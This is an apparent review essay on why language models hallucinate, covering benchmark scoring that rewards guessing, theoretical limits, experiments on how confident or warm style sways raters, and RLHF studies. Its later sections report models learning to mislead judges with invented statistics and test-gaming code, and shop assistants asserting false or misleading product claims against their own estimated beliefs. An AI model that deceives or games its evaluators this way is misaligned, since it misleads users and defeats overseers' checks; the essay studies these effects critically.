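A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) A test can create the same incentive, perhaps more clearly, by giving $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

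The penalty for wrong answers determines which model scores higher in OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, o4-mini scores $24-75L$ per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores $22-26L$. The older model scores higher only if $L$ is less than about 0.04. At $L=1$, the scores are −51 and −4, both lower than the 0 a model would get by refusing every question.

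In a later run, Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. The accuracy of the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test had come from abstaining, which lost it about 6 right answers per 100 questions but avoided about 56 wrong ones.

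Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful "I don't know" could earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

Artificial Analysis now gives abstention some weight. In version 5 of its Intelligence Index, announced in October 2026, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for non-hallucination. That 5% may discourage guessing more than its size suggests. Suppose the non-hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, and a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. If it guesses on one of the questions it had declined, a right answer adds about 0.05 points to the index and a wrong one subtracts 0.10. Guessing on this test therefore raises the expected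 score only when the guess has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right. But another 10% of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam, and the main score of the original exam gives no credit for abstaining.

### Telling the model how it will be graded

The right amount of caution varies, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about an elevator's weight limit. A model can adjust its caution to the penalty on a particular question only if it has been told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, in which each question comes with its scoring rule, so that the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

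They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four models and a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table gives scores per 100 questions without and with this method.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, errors cost 1 point and the rule is stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
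| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

For every model, the method looks harmful under ordinary accuracy and helpful under the open-rubric scores. The middle column is not quite comparable, because when errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the abstention step with an instruction to choose the better of the two answers. Its small gains therefore don't come from abstaining. Penalties also favored the method when the models were not told about them. With an unstated penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 28. Much of the method's advantage therefore comes from the penalty itself, and telling the models about it mainly makes the test fairer.

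The models were also overconfident when told the rule. They generally abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the extra method and would have done better by refusing every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how serious an error would be for them. The scoring also does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

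The experiment shows which methods rank higher on a scoreboard, but not how strongly scoreboards influence what developers build. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was slightly lower than its predecessor's, so the incentive to guess is not always decisive.

### What the bounds assume

Several assumptions are favorable to the model. The training text contains no errors, each fact has only one wording, and people ask about the same things the text covers. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold.

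The original theorem makes the model's task harder by assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which leaves a model no way to pick out the true ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves almost no room for a model to discover anything. The assumption may hold for birthdays, but many facts are related to others. Somebody who knows a person's hometown and profession can guess their college better than chance, and a chemist can tell which untested compounds are promising.

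Uzunoglu and colleagues add a category of unseen statements that are plausible but unproven. If each has an even chance of being true, a model that generates them will produce, on average, one discovery for every false statement. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, training on data with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct new predictions. Reducing hallucination by avoiding all uncertain statements could therefore also reduce a model's ability to find new truths.

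Models can also make errors when they know the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. When models had to reply with only a name, the share of answers naming the wrong person ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model setups. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to common associations that override the details of the question. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 meters away, presumably because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The once-seen rule does not predict these mistakes, and more data about the same facts might not prevent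 them.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* denies that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids it by answering only with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. They add that a small model may find it easier to recognize what it can't answer. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer.

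*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable. Its main proof lists all possible models and all possible questions in order, then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so that every model is wrong at least once. But the true answers are defined specifically to contradict the models, and "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. The proof therefore rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that declines the questions it can't answer.

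Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, further object that a model may fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never fail in use, if people hardly ever ask those questions. They prove that with enough good training data, the probability of hallucination can be made negligible. This is compatible with the bound on birthdays, where the data are insufficient because they lack the fact in question.

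Abstaining, however, can limit the range of statements a model produces. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied whether a model can produce only valid statements and still be able to produce all of them. In their setting, the model receives random examples from an unknown, infinite set of valid statements, and its only other information is a list of candidates for that set. A model that always outputs "I am a language model" makes no errors but conveys almost nothing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that a model can eventually produce new statements that are always valid, but their method covered less and less of the set as it became stricter. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most lists of candidates, a broad class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot achieve full coverage without errors.

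The difficulty disappears if the model also sees examples labeled as invalid. Ordinary text contains no such labels, but ratings and corrections in post-training can provide them, so Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that this feedback may be crucial. Their result applies as the number of examples grows without limit, and it does not give an error rate for any actual chatbot. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) similarly concludes, for a setting where timing matters, that some hallucination helps a model achieve breadth and that it can be minimized but not eliminated.

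### When the question does not settle the answer

Some limits come from the question itself. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a "reliability ceiling" as

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the desired output. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the prompt, measured in bits, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of it the prompt removes. Suppose there are 16 equally likely answers at first, which is 4 bits of uncertainty, and the prompt narrows them to four, which leaves 2 bits. The ceiling is then 0.5. It isn't an accuracy rate, since a guess among four answers would be right only 25% of the time.

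The shortfall has two parts. Majumdar calls the first part resolvable. For example, if the four remaining answers are the birthdays of four people with the same name, saying which person is meant would remove the uncertainty. Majumdar proves that retrieved documents or other added context can raise the ceiling by no more than the size of this resolvable part. The other part is subjective, as when someone asks for a good poem, and no document can settle it. Most factual questions are resolvable, so their ceiling can in principle reach 1.

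Length also matters in Majumdar's analysis. If each new token has at least a 1% chance of being an unacceptable error, and later text can't undo the error, then a 100-token passage has at most a 37% chance of being acceptable. This is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that facts late in a biography tended to be less accurate, although the theory doesn't prove that this was the cause.

Majumdar uses "reliability" to mean how much of the uncertainty a model's output resolves, so abstaining does not help a model reach the ceiling, though it does help somebody deciding whether to trust an answer. For example, a model asked for the birthday of one of four people with the same name can be fully dependable if it asks which person is meant.

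### Polish and accuracy over time

None of these results measures writing quality separately, but the "is it valid?" argument can treat bad grammar as another kind of error. Kalai and colleagues apply it to trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and chose each word based on the previous two. Such a model would use only the words "out of" to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It cannot distinguish the sentence that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error.

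Grammatical errors can disappear as models improve, but a calibrated base model has a minimum error rate on arbitrary facts that is set by its training data. This explains why a model that writes excellent prose can still make false statements. Kalai and Vempala note that hallucination was not a major problem for trigram models because they mostly produced gibberish.

Once a model's grammar is nearly perfect, it has little room to improve. The gap between fluency and accuracy could then widen much further only if accuracy fell, which the theory gives no reason to expect. The minimum error rate falls if new training data repeat more facts and rises if they add many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many large collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about constant as the collection grows. If that holds for facts in training text, the minimum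 error rate for base models would stay about the same, and so would the gap between nearly perfect grammar and accuracy on arbitrary facts.

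## Experiments on how people judge polished answers

Even if a model's error rate stayed the same, its errors would do more harm if people became less likely to notice them. Researchers have changed how answers are presented and measured what raters and readers think of them. Raters score or compare answers, and developers use their judgments to train and rank models. Readers want to know something and may act on the answer. These experiments can show that presentation affects belief, but not that newer models mislead people more than older ones, because that also depends on how often each model is wrong.

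Long before chatbots existed, psychologists found that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, for example because they have seen it before or because the print stands out clearly from the background. A common explanation is that ease feels like familiarity, and familiar statements are often true. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, lists this "truth effect" among the reasons why language models may seem designed to deceive. Judging truth by ease works reasonably well with human authors, who usually need to know a subject to write clearly about it, but a language model can write just as clearly about a dissertation that doesn't exist. Most of the experiments below vary tone, length or layout, which may also affect belief for reasons unrelated to ease.

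### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied what raters reward. They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, from four models of the time and from human writers. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error. Another group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

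Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what was in the request each lowered it much less. Training a model on such scores would therefore probably reward guessing over declining, as accuracy tests do. Bad grammar had no measurable effect, but only about 1% of the texts contained any, so even in 2023 raters saw little variation in basic fluency.

The crowdworkers also found it hard to judge truth separately from general quality. To check their attention, the researchers paired some answers with the wrong question. This didn't change whether the statements in those answers were true, and the researchers had asked the crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy on its own. But the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these answers. They had apparently decided that the answers were bad and then assumed that they were also false.

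In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone. They gave five models a hidden instruction to write as if either very knowledgeable about the topic or unfamiliar with it, and collected 1,500 texts in these and other styles. Crowdworkers again looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

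| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the texts where the researchers found the most. They reported a little over half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious texts, but only about one-eleventh as many in assertive texts.

The rise in the researchers' own column from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance, because they checked only about 60 texts in each of the five writing styles if the 300 texts were spread evenly. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for chance to explain. The crowdworkers' low effort probably contributed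 to it. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of texts, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Tone mattered more than vocabulary. Hosking and colleagues also told models to use either long words and technical terms or language suitable for a child, and the crowdworkers reported about the same number of factual errors either way. More assertive texts also received higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), but assertiveness may not have caused the higher scores, since better answers may naturally sound more assured. To find out what happens when developers train on such ratings, researchers have to compare evaluators' errors before and after RLHF.

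Asking raters to look for errors first may help. In the 2023 experiments, people who had just checked a text for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. This can work only if they find the errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. In this fairly direct comparison, fluency counted for more than accuracy. The paper proposes scoring accuracy separately from other qualities. Separate scores made language models better judges, particularly of accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments.

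Replacing human judges with language models does not remove the bias. Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that model judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety.

### Length and formatting in preference votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects preferences on a much larger scale. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a strength, $\beta$, and ranks the models by it. The chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths, in the same way that a reward model turns a difference in scores into a preference.

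In August 2024 the site's researchers added a correction called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe. It treats a difference in style almost as if it were another competitor with its own strength. For length alone, the formula is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B},$$

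where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. The votes determine $\gamma$, which measures how strongly length sways voters. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a $z$ of only 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. The full version adds similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1.2, and two equally strong models write answers of 600 and 300 tokens. Then $z$ is 0.33, the length term is 0.4, and the model with the longer answer wins 60% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would place it clearly ahead, but with style control, the length term would account for its lead and the two models would rank as equals.

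In the real ranking, the correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models and substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the features that Li and colleagues measured.

The correction may go too far, because the data are records of votes rather than results of an experiment. Li and colleagues point out that length and quality may have a common cause. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more likely to be right, so style control could take away credit that the model deserves. The corrected strength also doesn't measure accuracy, since it still goes up when voters prefer a short, plainly formatted answer that is confidently wrong.

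Samia Kabir and others compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones, in a study that Hosking and colleagues cite. People preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of its answers contained errors, and the researchers attributed this preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style. But people still usually chose the human answer, so the study is weaker evidence that style sways people's judgments than it may first appear.

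Leaderboards have since begun correcting for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a five-level measure of how positive or negative an answer sounds, partly because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. These corrections reduce what a developer can gain by padding answers, but only for the features they measure, which do not include the assertiveness that had a large effect on the crowdworkers.

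### Conversational style and warnings

Unlike paid raters, readers may have a personal interest in the answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes readers more likely to trust false health advice. Their preregistered experiment had 477 participants. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the researchers told participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received misinformation in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

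People trusted the chatbot more when its replies were highly conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people relying less on the common assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and don't detect emotions. This explanation differs from the truth effect because it concerns the speaker's apparent character rather than how easy the text is to read.

All the participants received misinformation, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or more trusting of all claims. More trust would be harmful with this chatbot but useful with a reliable one that people trusted too little.

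The researchers also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click one if they wished, and the rest had none of these. McVerry reports that nearly half of those with a choice checked the information, and that trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone did not lower it. People who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, but the compulsory button avoids this problem.

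A disclaimer also had little effect in an experiment in Germany. Researchers showed 508 adults a chatbot's account of nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. Those who read the warning rated the chatbot slightly less trustworthy and its account slightly less credible, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both were roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, less than half the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The ratings depended far more on what people already thought of chatbots.

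One possible reason is that people ignored the warning, since 55% of participants failed a memory check on what they had been told about the data sources. But excluding them did not make the effect significant. The chatbot's account was also correct, so distrusting it would not have made people's beliefs more accurate. A general disclaimer may not change trust much, but the experiment did not test whether one helps people spot false claims.

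In a second experiment with 1,059 adults, the same team showed some people the account all at once, under headings, and others the same information as a chat that appeared gradually with typing indicators. People rated the gradual version as more objective, trustworthy and credible, whether it was attributed to a chatbot or a scientist. They trusted the scientist more than the chatbot, with average ratings of 5.64 and 5.11 out of 7.

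### Warmth when readers can check the answer

Outside an experiment, people can often look up an answer before acting on it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether this protects them from wrong answers. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed a chatbot's answer beside each one. For every participant, three of the six answers were wrong. Participants had a web search button and could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

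Some participants had a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. The warm version gave the same answers but added emojis and emotional language, began with "Amazing question!" and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.78 out of 7 for warmth compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so the contrast was smaller than the researchers may have hoped.

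Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (estimated effect 0.72 in log-odds, $p = 0.030$). Somebody with a 50% chance of following the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of following the warm one. But the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with effects ranging from an 8% increase in the odds to a nearly fourfold one.

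Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases reliance on wrong answers. But the estimated effect of warmth on agreement with right answers was almost as large, at 0.66, and narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.057$). Warmth may just make people more inclined to agree, and the results don't show that it makes them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Warmth also did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong ($p = 0.347$). This is less surprising given that each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The evidence that warmth changes how often people agree with a chatbot is stronger than the evidence that it makes them answer fewer questions correctly.

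People still relied on wrong answers even when they could check them. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Whether they checked had little to do with the chatbot's warmth or the accuracy of its answer. People who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit other sites.

Checking also helped less than might be expected. Visits to ordinary websites did not predict better answers, although visits to other AI tools did. The choice of questions probably explains part of this. The researchers wanted questions that were difficult for chatbots, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The answer at the time was Suriname, but the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana. Checking would probably work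 better on ordinary questions, where the top search results are usually right.

### A polite chatbot that misled fewer people

A friendlier tone can also have the opposite effect. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a difficult quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. Some worked alone, some had a neutral chatbot and some had a polite one, which added phrases such as "with respect". The researchers had written the chatbot's answers in advance with the help of commercial AI tools, making 21 correct and nine false but plausible. For example, the chatbot might credit an obscure Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni, rather than the architect Julia Morgan, with designing Hearst Castle in California.

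Students chose the invented answer on 25% of questions with the neutral chatbot and 20% with the polite one. Both groups accepted the chatbot's correct answers at about the same rate. Pak and colleagues conclude that politeness had modest effects, making students more cautious and slightly better at telling true answers from false ones.

The effect may have been larger. The 25% and 20% appear to be shares of all 30 questions, not of the nine with invented answers. If they were shares of the nine, students with the polite chatbot could have scored no more than about 67%, even if they had got the question right every time they rejected an invented answer, but they averaged 69%. If the percentages are shares of all 30, the human false positive rates were high, with students accepting about 83% of the neutral chatbot's invented answers and 67% of the polite one's.

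Students still scored much higher with the neutral chatbot (68%) than alone (39%). But a student who copied every chatbot answer would have scored 70%, so the students' own judgment added nothing on average. This was despite seeing after each question whether they had been right, from which they could learn that the chatbot made mistakes.

It isn't clear why politeness helped. Students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, so they may have read its answers more carefully. Pak and colleagues suggest that the tone may have attracted attention because it was unusual. The polite text could also be awkward. The account of Fabbroni ends with the claim that his forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry", an odd phrase in an encyclopedia-style answer. If the rewriting made the text less fluent, that may have made readers suspicious. The experiment would then be consistent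 with the truth effect, and with the finding that a warm, enthusiastic chatbot gets more agreement.

The harm from a persuasive style also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and the researchers chose that rate in all of these experiments. Pak and colleagues set it at 30%, Yazan and colleagues at 50%, and Liao and Sundar at 100%. The results therefore don't show how many false beliefs a chatbot would cause in ordinary use.

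## Experiments that train models on human approval

Training can change a model's error rate as well as its persuasiveness, so the most direct test of whether training on human approval favors tone over truth is to compare a model's answers before and after it. Such experiments have had opposite results, and much of the difference depends on how much the raters, or the reward models used in their place, could check.

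### More approval without more right answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues distinguish three rewards. True correctness is what a developer wants, but establishing it can take experts working without a time limit. Human judgment is what one person concludes in the time available. The training reward is an automatic substitute for human judgment, usually a reward model, and is the only one the language model learns from. If the substitute has the same weaknesses as people, training can raise both the reward and the human ratings without producing more correct answers.

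The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, Llama 2 answered questions from a set called QuALITY, which are about passages of about 5,000 tokens. It had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. In the second, DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs for problems from a collection called APPS. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

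For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments on this kind of task and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of their judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, slightly below the correlation of 0.63 between judges.

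Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer, though most people would need well over ten minutes to read a passage that long. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct judgments and didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after training.

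| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Human false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The false positive rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

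General leniency doesn't seem to explain the task-specific result either. About half the answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the share of wrong answers accepted would by itself have raised approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by only 6, so the judges probably accepted fewer of the right answers than before. They also put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

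Wen and colleagues read the judges' comments to find out what had changed. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was better. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

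The programs, however, became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and approval still rose. One program from the trained model passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but every test the judge wrote. The original model's clearer program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test. Training improved what the judges relied on, which was fluent argument in one task and results on a few simple tests in the other.

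### What the model and the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the experiment with the original code and found that the model had rarely received enough of the passage to answer. The code cut each passage off at 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained the information needed. The reward models received none of the passage. A table in the original paper's appendix lists the inputs without the passage, but the paper never discusses how omitting it might affect the results.

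A model in that position can usually only guess. In the rerun, Chandna and colleagues found that the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The reward model could not identify the right letter, so it could not penalize this, but it could still reward an argument that sounded right.

They then repaired the setup for one of the three cases, the questions scored by the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had it reason step by step. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the full passage. But accuracy still did not fall as the training reward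 rose, so the original decline may also have depended on the older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that popular training software often shortens texts and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may still have this problem. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either. This may be a fair description of some rating work, but withholding the passage means the experiment tests what happens when the source of the reward can't check the answer and the model usually can't find it. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about RLHF in general than the original paper's title suggests.

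The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

The critique also leaves open whether RLHF makes the remaining errors more convincing, because nobody judged the repaired model's answers. Even if it does, better accuracy can outweigh a large increase in persuasiveness. Suppose the repaired model's human false positive rate rose as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%. The repaired model makes 51 errors per 100 questions before training and 28 after, so judges would accept about 24 false answers before and 20 after. In the original experiment, where accuracy hardly changed, the same calculation gives about 22 before and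 35 after.

### Two ways to raise approval

A simple formula shows why access to the passage matters so much. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that raters accept, and $f$ the share of wrong answers they accept (the human false positive rate). Then

$$\text{approval} = pa + (1-p)f.$$

Training can raise approval by producing more right answers or by making wrong answers more acceptable to raters. Suppose half the answers are right ($p = 0.5$), and raters accept 90% of the right ones ($a = 0.9$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($f = 0.4$). Raising $p$ by 10 percentage points adds $10(a-f)$ points of approval, and raising $f$ by 10 adds $10(1-p)$. Here either change adds 5 points, so training will probably favor whichever is easier for the model to learn.

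If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, $a$ equals $f$ and giving more right answers doesn't raise approval. The reward models that never saw the passage were close to this case. The formula also implies that making errors more convincing raises approval less as errors become rarer. If 95% of answers are right, raising the false positive rate by 10 percentage points adds only half a point of approval. The incentive to be convincing is strongest on hard tasks, where models are often wrong and raters struggle to notice.

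### Rewarding satisfaction before the facts come out

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop to compare Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The assistant could see some or all of the products' features. The shopper could see only the prices and had to ask about anything else, with little way to check the answers.

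The researchers varied the information the assistant had about whether the cheapest product included a feature the shopper wanted. When the product had the feature, the Llama 3 model claimed so 87.5% of the time before RLHF and 97.8% after. When the information did not cover the feature, the model still claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

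The three situations were equally frequent, so these figures also show how much a shopper could learn from a positive answer. Before RLHF, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims that the product had the feature. After RLHF, it supported only 39%. If a shopper had ignored the assistant and always assumed that the feature was present, the information would have supported that assumption in 33% of cases.

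The models had not simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues also put the question to them in multiple-choice form and used the probabilities of the possible replies as an estimate of what each model "believed". They then calculated a Bullshit Index,

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the estimated belief that a statement is true and whether the model asserts it. The index is near 0 if assertions closely follow beliefs, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. (A model that consistently asserted the opposite of its beliefs would also score near 0, because the index measures indifference to truth, not dishonesty.) RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The training had mainly changed what the models reported, so giving them more knowledge would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

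The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it to mean speech produced without regard for truth. The paper divides it into four categories, and the table gives the reported percentage increase in each after RLHF. The second set of tests covers 100 kinds of AI assistant, and the third covers political topics.

| Category | Meaning | Shopping | Other assistants | Politics |
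|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Flowery language with no substance | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

User satisfaction also rose after RLHF. More than 80% of answers in the shop received the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. Paltering became more harmful. Its estimated effect on how well a purchase served the shopper went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the effect of unverified claims stayed about the same. A test that counts only false statements would miss this harm, because paltering misleads with true ones.

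The increases outside the shop are much smaller, which suggests the habit carried over only partly to tasks the models weren't trained on. The category counts are also less certain than the results on product features. OpenAI's language model o3-mini assigned the categories and agreed with the majority of human raters in 70–90% of cases. But the human raters agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, so the categories are hard to apply.

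### Changing only the tone

Approval training changes many things at once, so the harm might come from the reward rather than from the style it encourages. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, changed the style without rewarding approval. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the result, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

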